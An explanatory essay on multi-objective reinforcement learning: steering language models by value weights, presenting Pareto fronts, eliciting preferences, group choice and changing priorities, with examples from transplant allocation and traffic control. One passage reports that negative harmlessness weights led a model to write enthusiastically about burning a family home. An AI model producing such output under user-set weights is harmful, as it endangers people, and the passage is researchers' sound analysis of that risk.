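Sorensen and colleagues want AI systems to serve people with different values, and argue that standard training fits models to an average person and treats disagreement as noise. One of their proposals is steerable pluralism, in which a model can faithfully reflect a requested value, culture or school of thought. Vamplew and colleagues propose multi-objective reinforcement learning for building such systems, with one objective for each value. To serve a whole group, designers would give each person a utility function over the same values and combine these functions, for example by giving extra weight to whoever is worst off. In 2024 Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that did all of this.

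They point out that most algorithms handle only two to four objectives efficiently, while the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists ten. Work from 2026 has not reached ten. Lee and colleagues go up to three objectives, and Karouzos and Aletras test two and leave more for later. Rame and colleagues averaged four language specialists, but only with equal weights. Ten adapters would be easy to store but hard to test, because weighting ten values in steps of 0.1 gives 92,378 combinations. A 2024 system by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues handles 19 objectives, but it adapts the trade-off to the context, so users don't choose it directly.

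Finding suitable rewards may be harder still. Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour are qualities of a reply, whereas Schwartz's list contains values such as tradition and security. Developers would need reward models trained on the judgements of people who hold these values. Vamplew and colleagues see the PRISM dataset, which records individuals' priorities, as a major step forward, but it is entirely in English and comes from online workers.

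Sorensen and colleagues concede that their steerability test assumes a scalarization and is therefore incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable. If Chang is right about hard choices, some users will have no weights to enter in advance.

### Who sets the weights

Researchers set the weights in the experiments, but in ordinary training the developer fixes them before release, and companies and users get one model. There is at least one public precedent for giving users more control. In 2023 the chip maker Nvidia released downloadable chat models, trained with a method called SteerLM, that let users request levels of qualities such as helpfulness and humour. These settings don't specify what the model should do when it can't deliver all the requested levels. A company can also build its own control from models that others have published, as Shi and colleagues did with their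 three models.

Whoever offers such a control has to decide which settings to allow. Shi and colleagues showed that their method also accepts negative weights. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model wrote enthusiastically about setting fire to a family home. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful replies and restrict them where necessary. Rame and colleagues favour personalisation within limits, partly because they worry that people will use it to reinforce their own biases. Under both proposals, the developer or the deploying company still determines the range of settings, the objectives and the reward models, and the user chooses a setting within that range.

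Users may not fully control the trade-off they choose. *MATO* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the preference weights while the model writes, raising those of neglected preferences and lowering those of dominant ones. A fixed parameter limits how far the weights can move from the user's original choice. If the developer sets a loose limit, the software may raise the weight on humour halfway through a reply, even if the user deliberately set it low.

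## Showing people the options and obtaining a choice

People choosing a policy for a transplant system or a city's traffic can't try out the options as easily as someone adjusting a language model's weights, who can read a few replies and then adjust again. They have to choose from descriptions of the policies, usually their value vectors. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, worked on this problem with the city of Amsterdam. They simulated 256 traffic-control settings for one of the city's busiest areas at rush hour and recorded delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing the dominated settings left 75, each with 11 scores, so an expert comparing them all would have to take in 825 numbers.

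### Plots, pruning and clusters

With two objectives, one chart shows the whole front. A third objective can go on a depth axis or into the colour of the dots, but with four or more, designers usually have to split the front across several charts. Showing every pair of eleven objectives takes 55 charts, and a good policy can look bad in most of them. For example, on a chart of the hospital robot's deliveries against quiet, policy E looks like an option to delete, even if it keeps furthest from patients.

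A parallel-coordinates plot fits everything on one chart, with a vertical axis for each objective and a line across the axes for each policy. This works for a dozen policies, but with 75 the lines are hard to tell apart, and people mostly notice trade-offs between adjacent axes.

Designers can also show fewer policies. The simplest way is to delete any policy whose scores are within some tolerance of those of a policy already kept, but the result depends on which policy the program keeps first. Suppose three policies score (7, 6), (6, 7) and (5, 8), and the tolerance is 1 on each score. If the program starts with (6, 7), it deletes the other two, but if it starts with (7, 6), it deletes only (6, 7) and shows two policies. Pruning by score also deletes policies that score similarly to a kept policy but behave differently, such as the route through the service corridor when the program has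 already kept the one through the palliative ward.

Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore group policies by behaviour as well as by score. Their program runs each policy 50 times and picks out the five states where the choice of action matters most. It measures this by the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The five states represent the policy's behaviour. The program then calculates two distances between every pair of policies, one between their value vectors and one between their lists of states. In a good clustering, policies are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. A clustering may group policies well by value but poorly by behaviour, so the program treats the two as separate objectives and gives the user a range of clusterings, which form a second, smaller Pareto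 front.

Osika and colleagues compared this with k-medoids, a standard method that builds clusters around central members and uses one distance at a time. They scored each method's clusterings by hypervolume. Their method led by 1.73 to 1.66 on a simulated highway and by 2.46 to 2.42 on a robot arm, and trailed by 2.61 to 2.62 on a mining task. Its only large lead, 2.45 to 1.75, was on the fourth problem, which the paper calls a mountain car in one place and a lunar lander in another.

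The highway case is more informative than these scores. It has only 12 policies, all of which avoid collisions, so the remaining trade-off is between speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. Clusters by score and clusters by behaviour agreed about as often as expected by chance. Videos of the important states showed why. Of three fast policies with similar scores, two overtook flexibly, while the third stayed far behind the car in front, which Osika and colleagues think could be dangerous on a real road.

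However, their compromise clustering still put all three in the same cluster. They suggest showing non-technical users one representative of each cluster, so a user who saw one of the flexible drivers would not learn about the third policy. They have not tested the method on users, and they call user studies a critical next step.

### How a display can steer the choice

Even an accurate display can bias people towards one option. If a bar chart of the robot's quiet scores starts at 5 instead of 0, D's bar is twice as tall as C's, although the scores are 7 and 6. Ward staff who glance at the chart may give up three deliveries for a difference they would hardly hear.

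Clustering raises a similar problem. C and D are closer to each other than to any other policy on the front, so a program that makes three clusters will put them together. Neither of the two is more central, so the program has to pick a representative arbitrarily. If it shows D, a hospital that weighs deliveries and quiet equally gets 5.5 points instead of the 6.5 that C offers. If it shows C, a hospital that needs a quiet score of 7 every night loses the only policy that provides both that score and four deliveries. Showing the cluster's average, (5.5, 6.5), would be worse, because no single policy has those scores.

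The order of the options matters most when people can't rank them. Suppose the software shows two policies at a time and carries the winner forward to the next comparison. Staff who find neither better may keep the one they already have, so whether they end up with A or C depends on which the software showed first. Designers can reduce this risk by varying the order and checking whether the same people choose the same policy a second time.

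### Asking a few questions

Software can ask people to compare a few policies, instead of displaying the whole set, and infer the rest of their preferences from the answers. This can be very quick if utility is a weighted sum. Staff who prefer C to A must put a weight w below 2/3 on deliveries. If they also prefer C to B, w is above 4/11, or about 0.364. C is the best policy everywhere between these limits, so two answers are enough to select it without a more precise value of w.

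A good choice of questions saves effort. Comparing A with B first never settles the matter, because the winner still has to face C. If the software compares B with C first and the staff prefer B, they are done. With every weight equally likely, this takes 1.64 questions on average instead of 2. The same method works with more objectives, where w is a list of weights and a preference for policy x over policy y rules out every list that fails

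w · (V(x) − V(y)) > 0

If we do not assume a weighted sum, the same two answers do not rule out D, so the staff need a third comparison. Finding the favourite among Amsterdam's 75 settings with certainty would take 74 comparisons.

People are also inconsistent. Suppose w is 0.6, so C scores 6.6 and A scores 6, and the staff misjudge each policy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. They will pick A about 20 percent of the time. After one such answer, software that treats every answer as exact would rule out any w below 2/3 and never offer C again.

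Zintgraf and colleagues address both difficulties with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each policy's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. An answer about one policy also changes the estimates for policies with similar scores. The model treats each answer as a comparison of noisy utilities, so later answers can outweigh a single mistake. The next question is about the policy with the greatest expected improvement over the current favourite. Questions cover only achievable policies, partly to avoid raising unrealistic hopes.

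Since every objective is desirable, the software can also add imaginary comparisons without asking the user, in which an ideal option beats each policy and a worst-case option loses to it. It starts from the guess that people weigh all the objectives equally. In simulations this guess helped at first but hurt later, so the software drops it after five questions. A user who stops after three questions may therefore receive a policy that depends a good deal on equal weights they didn't choose.

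One study compared several types of question. In pairwise comparison, the user chooses between the current winner and a new policy. In ranking, the user inserts each new policy into an ordered list. In clustering, the user names one best policy and sorts the others into good and bad. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally found the best policies, and pairwise comparison did worst, especially when the answers were noisy.

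The difference was smaller with real people. Fifty workers recruited online chose among job offers that varied in salary, days at home and length of probation, with one minute for each type of question. In that time they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and they reached similar utility with all three types. They most often preferred ranking, although more of them felt that the pairwise version captured what they wanted. Clustering was the least popular, though the researchers had expected it to be the easiest.

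The researchers gave these participants a description of a person and asked them to choose as that person would, not according to their own preferences. This let the researchers score the results, but it tests whether people can apply a utility function that somebody has described to them, and in the hospital's case nobody can describe one.

In Amsterdam, two municipal experts did use their own judgement. They looked at 20 and 22 settings with pairwise questions and at 12 and 8 with ranking, stopping when they were satisfied. Each session took about two to six minutes. Both preferred ranking because it made comparison easier. They chose the same setting with ranking but different ones with pairwise questions, so at least one expert's choice changed with the form of the question. With two people this may be chance, but it is a reason to ask in more than one way before putting a choice into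 practice.

### When the answer is "neither"

Suppose the nurses compare A with C and reply that neither is better. The software could record a tie. Under a weighted sum, a tie would fix w at exactly 2/3, which is too precise a conclusion to draw from nurses who said they can't decide.

The software could instead infer that the nurses accept a range of weights that includes values on both sides of 2/3. If they also prefer C to B, the whole range lies above 0.364. These two answers rule out B and show that the hard choice is between A and C. To rule out a tie, the software can apply the small-improvement test by asking again with C's quiet score raised to 6.5.

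*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, July 2026) describes a framework in which a person compares two recorded runs and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. According to the paper, common practice is to discard "incomparable" answers, but this framework keeps them. The software is given the number of objectives but not each run's scores on them, which it has to learn from the answers.

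Let δ be the list of differences in utility between the two runs, with one entry for each of d objectives. The model gives each answer a score:

first is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
equal: α
incomparable: γ√d × SD(δ) + β

SD is the standard deviation, which is large when the objectives disagree. The constants α and β describe how readily this person calls things equal or incomparable, and γ describes how strongly a conflict between objectives raises the probability that the person answers "incomparable". The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which many designers use to learn a single reward from comparisons.

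The next table applies the model to the robot, using deliveries and quiet directly as utilities, with α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 0.5. Policy C′ has the same scores as C.

| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C′ | 20% | 20% | 53% | 7% |
| C and E | 76% | 1% | 17% | 7% |
| C and A | 28% | 1% | 17% | 54% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The pattern is sensible, but the standard deviation is a rough measure of conflict because it is also large when one option is much better on one objective and slightly better on the rest, where there is no conflict. A suitable γ solves this for two or three objectives. With four or more, no value of γ both detects every strong conflict and keeps "incomparable" less likely than a clear preference whenever one option is better on every objective.

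Fitting such a model means finding the parameters that make people's answers most probable. This is much easier if the fitting loss is convex, because a program that keeps reducing the loss will then reach its lowest value. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model of the four answers can make the loss convex in the utility differences. They consider a model reasonable if its most likely answer is a clear preference when one option is far better on every objective, "equal" when the options match, and "incomparable" when each option is far better on some objective.

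The contradiction appears along a single line. Start with a pair in which the first option is far better on deliveries and far worse on quiet, shrink both differences to zero, and continue to the mirror image. "Incomparable" must be the most probable answer at both ends, and "equal" in the middle. Convexity requires the negative logarithm of each answer's probability to be a convex curve along this line, and a convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat. The steps are then:

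1. "Incomparable" has more than a quarter of the probability at both ends, so its curve levels off there and its probability is a constant, p.
2. "Equal" must be above p in the middle and below p at the ends. A convex curve allows this only if the probability of "equal" falls to zero at both ends.
3. The two clear preferences then share 1 − p at each end, with less than p each. Since "equal" exceeds p in the middle, p is below one half, so both preferences keep some probability at both ends. By the argument in step 1, they are constant too.
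4. If the other three answers are constant, so is "equal", and it can't rise in the middle.

A fitting program may therefore stop at a local minimum that isn't the best fit. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error by two terms. One shrinks as people answer more questions, but the other doesn't, because it is proportional to how often they answer "incomparable". The researchers can still find the best fit for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they have no efficient method for three.

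Even when the learned objectives fit the answers perfectly, they may not be the true ones. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets would produce the same answers. With two, the software recovers the objectives except for their names and how strongly they conflict, because it has to guess γ. If the guess is five times too high, weights from 0 to 1 on the learned objectives cover only true weights from 0.4 to 0.6. For the robot, C is the only best policy in that range. Every policy the software finds would be undominated, but the set would leave out A and B, which some people prefer.

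The framework is most useful when nobody can write down the rewards. But the hospital already measures deliveries and quiet, so the staff's answers only need to narrow the range of weights. If the staff still answer "neither" once that range is settled, further questions won't help. The software should then show them the remaining policies and let them commit to one, as Chang would advise. It should also record that they chose it without preferring it, so that later systems don't learn a preference the staff never had, a mistake Wang warns of.

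### Whether more options help

People offered too many options may put off the decision or regret it afterwards, an effect psychologists call choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was practically zero, but results varied widely between studies, and the researchers could not identify conditions that reliably produce overload.

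Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, reached a different result with 99 observations of 7,202 participants. They found a significant overall effect after accounting for four factors. Overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, and they want to decide with little effort. Zhang and Xu, who try to reconcile the findings, say the research is widely seen as inconsistent, even among meta-analyses.

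The two meta-analyses are compatible if overload in some studies cancels out benefits in others. In that case the average effect matters less than whether the conditions for overload are present, and choosing from a coverage set seems to meet most of them. The options are complex, and removing the dominated ones removes the easy comparisons. People are almost by definition unsure of their preferences, because otherwise they would have stated their weights at the start. They may also want to save effort, though this is more likely for a nurse at the end of a shift than for a committee with a year to decide.

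But this extrapolates from research largely about consumers, and a shorter list can also do harm. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) reports experiments on charitable giving in which more options improved both the donations and the donors' experience, and concludes that donors suffered from too little choice. A reasonable compromise is to start with a handful of well-separated policies and let people ask for more in the region that interests them. For example, a hospital hesitating between B and C would discover D when it asked for more policies in that region.

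### Fronts that reached decision-makers

The best-documented choice from a Pareto front is about how to allocate donor lungs in the United States. It involved simulation and optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, but the people choosing faced the same task. Since 2018 the national transplant network has been replacing its priority groups with a single score for each patient. For lungs, the score is a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, and distance from the donor, and a committee had to set the weights. Such committees used to try one set of weights at a time in a simulator, and designing the kidney system took a decade and more than 30 simulated options.

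Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe how they presented the lung committee with curves to choose from. They simulated 10,000 random sets of weights, 20 times each, and trained simple models to predict 47 outcomes from the weights. An optimiser could then find, in close to real time, the weights that best achieved a given outcome. One chart showed the lowest possible number of waiting-list deaths for each typical transport distance, provided that differences in access by blood type and height did not grow. As the weight on proximity fell from 40 to 5 percent, organs travelled further and fewer patients died waiting. The curve flattened at a weight of about 10 percent, where the median transport distance was about 175 nautical miles.

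The committee eventually proposed 10 percent. It also gave children a weight of 20 percent, after the analysis showed that their transplant rate stopped rising once the weight reached 15 to 20 percent. An informal estimate had put the necessary weight at 30 percent. The proposal opened for public comment in August 2021, the network's board approved it that December, and it took effect on 9 March 2023. Papalexopoulos and colleagues project about 20 percent fewer deaths on the waiting list, and an independent simulation projected about 40 percent fewer.

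Choosing the point where a curve flattens involves a judgement about value. On the robot's front, that point is C. Each delivery the hospital gives up adds two points of quiet between A and C, but only 0.57 between C and B. Stopping at C is right if a delivery is worth between 0.57 and 2 points of quiet, but a ward whose patients can't sleep may have good reason to continue towards B. Similarly, stopping at 10 percent assumes that the few additional lives beyond it don't justify the additional transport.

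Papalexopoulos and colleagues did check whether the curve's shape depended on the measure they plotted. They redrew it with transport cost and with the share of organs that travel by air, and it flattened at about 10 percent each time. The official simulations then compared weights of 10, 15 and 20 percent, so the committee could see what its choice would give up on one side. However, the vertical axis showed deaths on the waiting list partly because the simulator predicts them well. The analysts chose not to focus on survival after the transplant because it is harder to predict. The chart also had no axis for age, although the independent simulation projected fewer transplants for candidates aged 65 or older.

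*Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019) presents a front for liver allocation and leaves the choice open. Its companion website lets readers compare the results of the simulated rules, including by age, gender and race. Wang explains that the rules come from seven schemes, one of which ranks patients across the country by urgency minus a penalty for distance. Papalexopoulos and colleagues say they are now working with the network on livers, kidneys, pancreases and hearts, but they report no final choice of liver policy.

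*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) is a demonstration that examines how Belgium could have left its first lockdown. An agent decides how far to restrict contacts at work, at school and in leisure time in a simulated population with ten age groups. It learns a Pareto front of policies that trade off the spread of the disease against the social burden of the restrictions. These policies keep the burden low when few people are in hospital. The study was published well after the decisions it models and is meant to improve future ones.

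Officials who used such a front would find some trade-offs already made. Social burden is a single number, so the researchers had to decide how a lost school day compares with a lost evening out. An official who thinks schools matter more can't express this by choosing another point on the front. Expressing it would require separate objectives for schools and leisure, which would give the official a larger set to choose from.

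Osika and colleagues mention reservoir management, a standard application of multi-objective methods, mainly to warn that two policies may have similar average results but very different risks of disaster. The operator therefore needs to see how each policy performs in the worst years, as well as on average, before choosing.

### Choosing as a group

The people in a hospital, a city or a transplant network seldom share one set of preferences, and voting is an obvious way to choose a policy. Majority voting works well for the robot's policies when there are two objectives and each voter scores policies by a weighted sum. Everyone who ranks A first prefers C to B, and everyone who ranks B first prefers C to A. So unless a majority ranks A first or a majority ranks B first, C beats each of them in a head-to-head vote.

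This can fail with a third objective. Suppose three policies score X = (3, 1, 2), Y = (2, 3, 1) and Z = (1, 2, 3), and three equally large groups each care about a different objective. Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the chair calls a vote between X and Y, then one between the winner and Z, Z wins. Whichever policy is left out of the first vote wins the second, so the chair can pick the outcome by setting the order of the votes.

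Another approach is to agree on a formula. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two that account for fairness. The generalised Gini function sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. The Nash function multiplies the n utilities and takes the nth root, so it is zero if anyone's utility is zero.

Suppose the medical staff's utility is the robot's delivery score and the patients' utility is its quiet score. With weights of 2/3 on the worse-off group and 1/3 on the better-off one, the Gini function gives C 6.33, D 5, and A and B 3.33 each. The Nash function also ranks C first. If the engineers score quiet out of 100 instead of 10, the Gini function gives B 33.3 and C only 24.7. B, which delivers no medicine, now ranks first even though the function is meant to promote fairness. The Nash function still ranks C first, because stretching a scale multiplies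 every policy's score by the same factor. Some researchers prefer the Nash function for this reason. But its ranking does depend on where each scale starts. If the engineers add 20 to every quiet score on the original scale, A ranks first.

A group that adopts either formula must therefore agree on how to compare one person's utility with another's, including what counts as zero. This may be as contentious as the choice of policy. Members can make the comparison more concrete by asking whether they would accept the policy that each formula ranks highest.

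Both methods also depend on who takes part. According to Vamplew and colleagues, serving everyone affected requires that the objectives include everything any of them considers relevant and that the choice reflect all their interests. They warn that a utility function fixed in advance may represent only average preferences and neglect minority views. But a choice that reflects everyone's interests can't make up for a missing objective. If the hospital invites patients to vote only after the algorithm has run, they can choose among A, B, C and D but not E.

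The transplant network did better than this. Patients sit on its committees with transplant professionals, and anyone could comment on the lung policy before the board approved it. But the committee had seen the curves in March 2021, and it had already set the weights in the proposal that the public commented on in August. A 70-year-old candidate could object to those weights, but would have found it hard to argue for another point on the curve without seeing what it offered. Publishing the whole front with the proposal, as Bertsimas and colleagues did for livers, would let such people ask for a specific alternative. Some patients still couldn't take part, such as those too ill to attend or those who will join the waiting list years from now, so somebody has to speak for them when the group chooses.

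## Running the agent when the choice comes late, changes or never comes

The lung committee could spend months choosing its weights because the old allocation rules stayed in force until the new ones were ready. Roijers and colleagues describe a sequence of learning, selecting and executing that depends on a similar pause, in which people choose a policy before the agent acts on it. Many agents never get this pause, because a trade-off may come up while the agent is already acting, people may change their priorities halfway through a task, or nobody may be available to choose.

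### Decisions that come faster than answers

Wang explains that the planning software in a self-driving car selects one path from many candidates at every time step. In Zintgraf and colleagues' study, online workers took about four seconds to answer each pairwise question. If a driver took that long to answer one and the software selected ten paths a second, it would select 40 more before the answer came, and at 100 kilometres an hour the car would travel about 110 metres. A real driver would probably need longer, because the workers were already looking at the screen and the options did not move.

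Wang wants agents to recognise hard choices, but concedes that a car that handed all of them to its driver would defeat the purpose of automated driving and could create severe safety hazards. Wang says the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. While a trader weighs risk against return, for example, the price may move. Wang's proposed ensemble of reward models would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model, which would make the time problem slightly worse.

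Detecting a hard choice also doesn't resolve it, which Wang calls the resolution problem. People who find a choice hard can often deliberate until they prefer one option. An agent can pick arbitrarily, but to resolve the choice as people do, it would have to modify its own objectives, and Wang finds the trade-offs of allowing this unclear. For a car, the case against allowing it seems strong, because engineers test the car with particular weights and nobody would have tested the ones it adopted on the road.

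Agents that edit files or book travel can usually stop and wait, so the number of questions matters more than how quickly they are answered. If such an agent meets 60 choices an hour and its user needs 30 seconds to understand each one, the user spends half of every hour answering. Many users would probably start approving requests without reading them, and those approvals would not be evidence of what the users value.

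The agent can ask less often without deciding anything on the user's behalf. If the hospital staff have narrowed the set to two policies, the robot can follow the actions they share, and it needs an answer only when it reaches a state where they differ. Policies at neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in a single state, so if the staff are hesitating between two of them, the robot can begin its night's work and ask them as it nears that state, without losing anything by waiting.

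### Changing priorities halfway through

Sometimes the policies differ at the first step. In a new, simpler example, the robot starts the night by turning left to the loading bay or right to a parking space. From the loading bay, it can deliver all night and score (10, 0), meaning 10 deliveries and a quiet score of 0. If it comes straight back and parks instead, it scores (0, 4), because the trip has already woken some patients. From the parking space, it can stay there all night and score (0, 10), or set out late, rush and score (4, 0).

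Suppose the robot turns left, which is sensible if the hospital cares mostly about deliveries. It must then choose between (10, 0) and (0, 4), neither of which dominates the other. If it takes (0, 4), both of its choices looked undominated at the time, but the night's result is worse than (0, 10) on quiet and no better on deliveries.

A robot that tosses a coin whenever it must choose between undominated options ends half its nights at (0, 4) or (4, 0) and averages (3.5, 3.5). If it instead tosses one coin at the start, to choose between delivering all night and parking all night, it averages (5, 5). The robot therefore has to compare whole plans and stick to one, rather than only check each step for dominance.

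Fixed weights would prevent the waste. With weight w on deliveries, turning left is best when w is above 0.5, and after turning left the robot prefers (0, 4) only if w is below 2/7, or about 0.29. A small drop in w after the turn therefore doesn't change what the robot does. If w falls from 0.6 to 0.2, (0, 4) scores 3.2 and (10, 0) scores 2, so the robot should switch to (0, 4). A right turn would have allowed a score of 8, but the robot can no longer undo the left turn.

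A robot that expects its instructions to change should behave differently from the start. Suppose it can also wait in the lobby, from where it can reach (8, 0) or (0, 8). It can do better than either by turning left or right, so an algorithm that computes a Pareto coverage set will discard the lobby. But suppose the staff will say only after the first move whether deliveries or quiet matters tonight, and both are equally likely. A robot that has turned left or right will get 10 or 4 on the objective they name, or 7 on average, while a robot in the lobby will get 8 either way.

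The coverage set leaves out the lobby, which is the best first move, because the algorithm assumes that people choose before the agent acts. To include it, designers have to model the later instruction as an event that the robot will observe, and score each outcome by what the staff will want by then.

### When past rewards and chance matter

Choosing one step at a time can go wrong even if nobody's priorities change. In the example from Roijers and colleagues in which utility is the smaller of two totals, the best action depends on what the agent has already collected. A nurse who takes over midway and sees only the remaining options, (4, 4) and (0, 5), might well pick (4, 4) every time. If the agent has already collected (5, 0), this gives (9, 4), with a utility of 4, while (0, 5) would have given (5, 5), with a utility of 5. A screen that asks for a decision during a task should therefore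 show both what the agent has collected and what it can still collect.

Chance causes a less obvious problem, because the right action in one run may depend on other runs that went differently. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies a trader who flies to another planet and back, with three ways to travel in each direction.

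| Route | Chance of success | Average time, outward | Average time, back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The trader must complete at least 88 percent of journeys and, subject to that, spend as little time as possible. The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90 percent of the time. The average time is 14.5 units, which includes the 10 percent of journeys that fail on the way out and so have no return trip.

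A standard learning method found this plan in only one of 20 training runs. In 13 runs it learned to fly out indirectly and return directly, which also succeeds 90 percent of the time but takes longer, at 19.9. This happens because an agent on the second planet considers only how to get home from there. However it arrived, it takes the direct route, which is faster and meets the requirement by succeeding 90 percent of the time. The slow outward route is then the only safe one. When Ding and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate to remove random errors, all 20 runs settled on the slower plan, so noise was not the main cause.

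The researchers tried three remedies. The first had the agent choose its actions for several steps at once. The second subtracted a point for every failure, which lets the agent on the second planet take the risk of the outward trip into account. With a falling learning rate, all 20 runs then found the best plan. But when the researchers added one more stop to the direct outward route, which delayed the penalty, none of 20 runs at a constant learning rate found it. The third changed the algorithm to estimate how often a run reaches the current state and what happens on average in the runs that don't. After a direct outward trip, this version calculates an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, for returning directly and 90 percent for returning indirectly. It found the best plan in 15 of 20 runs, and the other five ended with plans that succeed 85 percent of the time.

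This result comes from one very small problem with one utility function. But a person consulted on the second planet could easily make the same mistake as the agent, because they would not see the failed journeys. For decisions that people judge by their average results, it is safer to ask them about the whole plan at the start than about each step as it comes.

### Rules for agents with incomplete preferences

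The traveller choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona can lose money in a similar way. Suppose the traveller has a ticket for the cheaper Barcelona trip and swaps it for Lisbon, since neither is better. An agency then offers the more expensive Barcelona trip in exchange for the Lisbon one. Again neither is better, so the traveller accepts and ends up paying 200 euros more for the same holiday. Philosophers call this a money pump, and some conclude from it that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options.

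Defenders of incomplete preferences can reply with a rule that forbids taking an option worse than one turned down earlier. The traveller may still swap Barcelona for Lisbon, but may not then accept the more expensive Barcelona trip. The rule also protects the robot, which gave up (0, 10) by turning left and so may not take (0, 4) later.

Critics object that the rule gives weight to options that no longer exist. Two travellers with the same tastes, Lisbon tickets and offer would have to act differently if only one had once held the cheaper Barcelona ticket. In the example of the two totals, by contrast, the past matters because the 5 points already collected still count. A defender can answer that the rule makes an agent carry out a sensible plan, and people often stick to plans for the same reason.

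A more serious objection, for an agent that serves other people, is that the rule prevents waste by letting an arbitrary pick complete the ranking early. After a left turn, the rule permits only (10, 0), so the robot settles the whole trade-off at the first junction, even if it turned left on a coin toss. Staff who expected to be consulted at the loading bay will have nothing left to decide.

It also gives the wrong answer when people have really changed their minds. If a patient who badly needs sleep arrives after the robot has turned left, (0, 4) is the best it can still do for her, and it shouldn't make noise all night just because (0, 10) is no longer available. So the rule should restrict the agent's own arbitrary picks but not new instructions from people. This requires the software to record which of its past choices somebody instructed and which it made arbitrarily.

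### One choice in advance, or a default

The simplest remedy is to choose once per deployment. In Wang's account of liver allocation, people choose among the rules beforehand, when they have time to weigh distance against urgency. When an organ arrives, the chosen rule ranks the candidates automatically. Similarly, a regulator could use simulation to compare how several complete driving policies distribute risk between passengers and pedestrians, then choose one before any car leaves the factory.

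The coverage set is still useful here because the choice comes after learning and before acting. But whoever chooses a policy also completes the ranking for situations they never considered. If the hospital picks C for ordinary nights, the robot will also run C on the night of a major accident, unless somebody has chosen another policy for emergencies.

If nobody chooses, the agent needs a default. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting each user on the policy that seems likely to suit them best. For example, the system might give a short answer to a spoken question, and use earlier interactions to set the starting policy for a familiar user. Some people will never change the default, so designers should justify it as they would a final choice.

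One reasonable way to choose a default is to pick the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall. For the hospital robot, C scores at most 4 points below the best available policy under any weighted sum, while A or B can fall 10 points short. This rule still involves a value judgement, because it treats an extreme weighting as seriously as a moderate one, but it protects people the designer knows nothing about.

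### Weights that change during use

Sometimes an outside source supplies new weights while the agent is working. In their survey, Roijers and colleagues call the weights in such online problems "dynamic, rather than unknown", because the agent has seen the weights for every step it has taken, though not for the steps ahead.

Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, test this with a simulated mining cart. The agent's only input is an image of the cart's surroundings. The cart leaves its base, can dig two kinds of ore at five mines, and sells what it has collected when it returns. The objectives are the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used, and the weights are their prices. In the default version, the possible prices fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. In one, fuel is so expensive that the cart should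 collect nothing.

Computing a whole coverage set in advance may take too long in this setting, and much of the computation would be for prices that never occur. Abels and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its total shortfall from the best policy over the whole period, including while it is learning. Earlier methods for small problems stored each old policy. When the weights changed, they resumed learning from the stored policy that scored best under the new weights. Abels and colleagues replace the stored policies with one preference-conditioned network.

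As such a network adapts to today's prices, it can forget what it learned for last month's. To prevent this, they train it on each recorded step twice, once for the current weights and once for weights drawn at random from those used earlier. A standard memory deletes its oldest records, so after a long period of cheap fuel it may contain hardly any examples of careful driving. Their version also keeps a store of complete runs whose totals differ widely. This varied memory improved every method, but of the methods they compared, only their network both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes and reached the best policies when prices changed regularly.

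The approach suits a mine because a market sets the prices, and nobody has to deliberate when they change. In a hospital, someone still has to decide that quiet now matters more and enter the new weight. The network also responds only to the current weights, so the agent would turn left whenever deliveries had the higher weight, even if the staff were likely to change their minds a minute later.

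### Learning from complaints

An agent can instead infer a change of priorities from how people react. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built a simulated household robot that collects rubbish and returns home. The room is laid out so that the robot can't finish the job without either leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail.

The robot learns policies for eight combinations of priorities and then stops learning. In use, it watches the user as it acts, and if the user becomes upset, it checks whether one of the listed harms has just happened. If so, it acknowledges and explains the harm, states what it will avoid from now on and gives avoiding that harm a higher priority, which switches it to another policy. The users were simulated too, and they became upset exactly when something they minded had happened. In a real home, a robot would find it much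 harder to interpret its owner's reactions.

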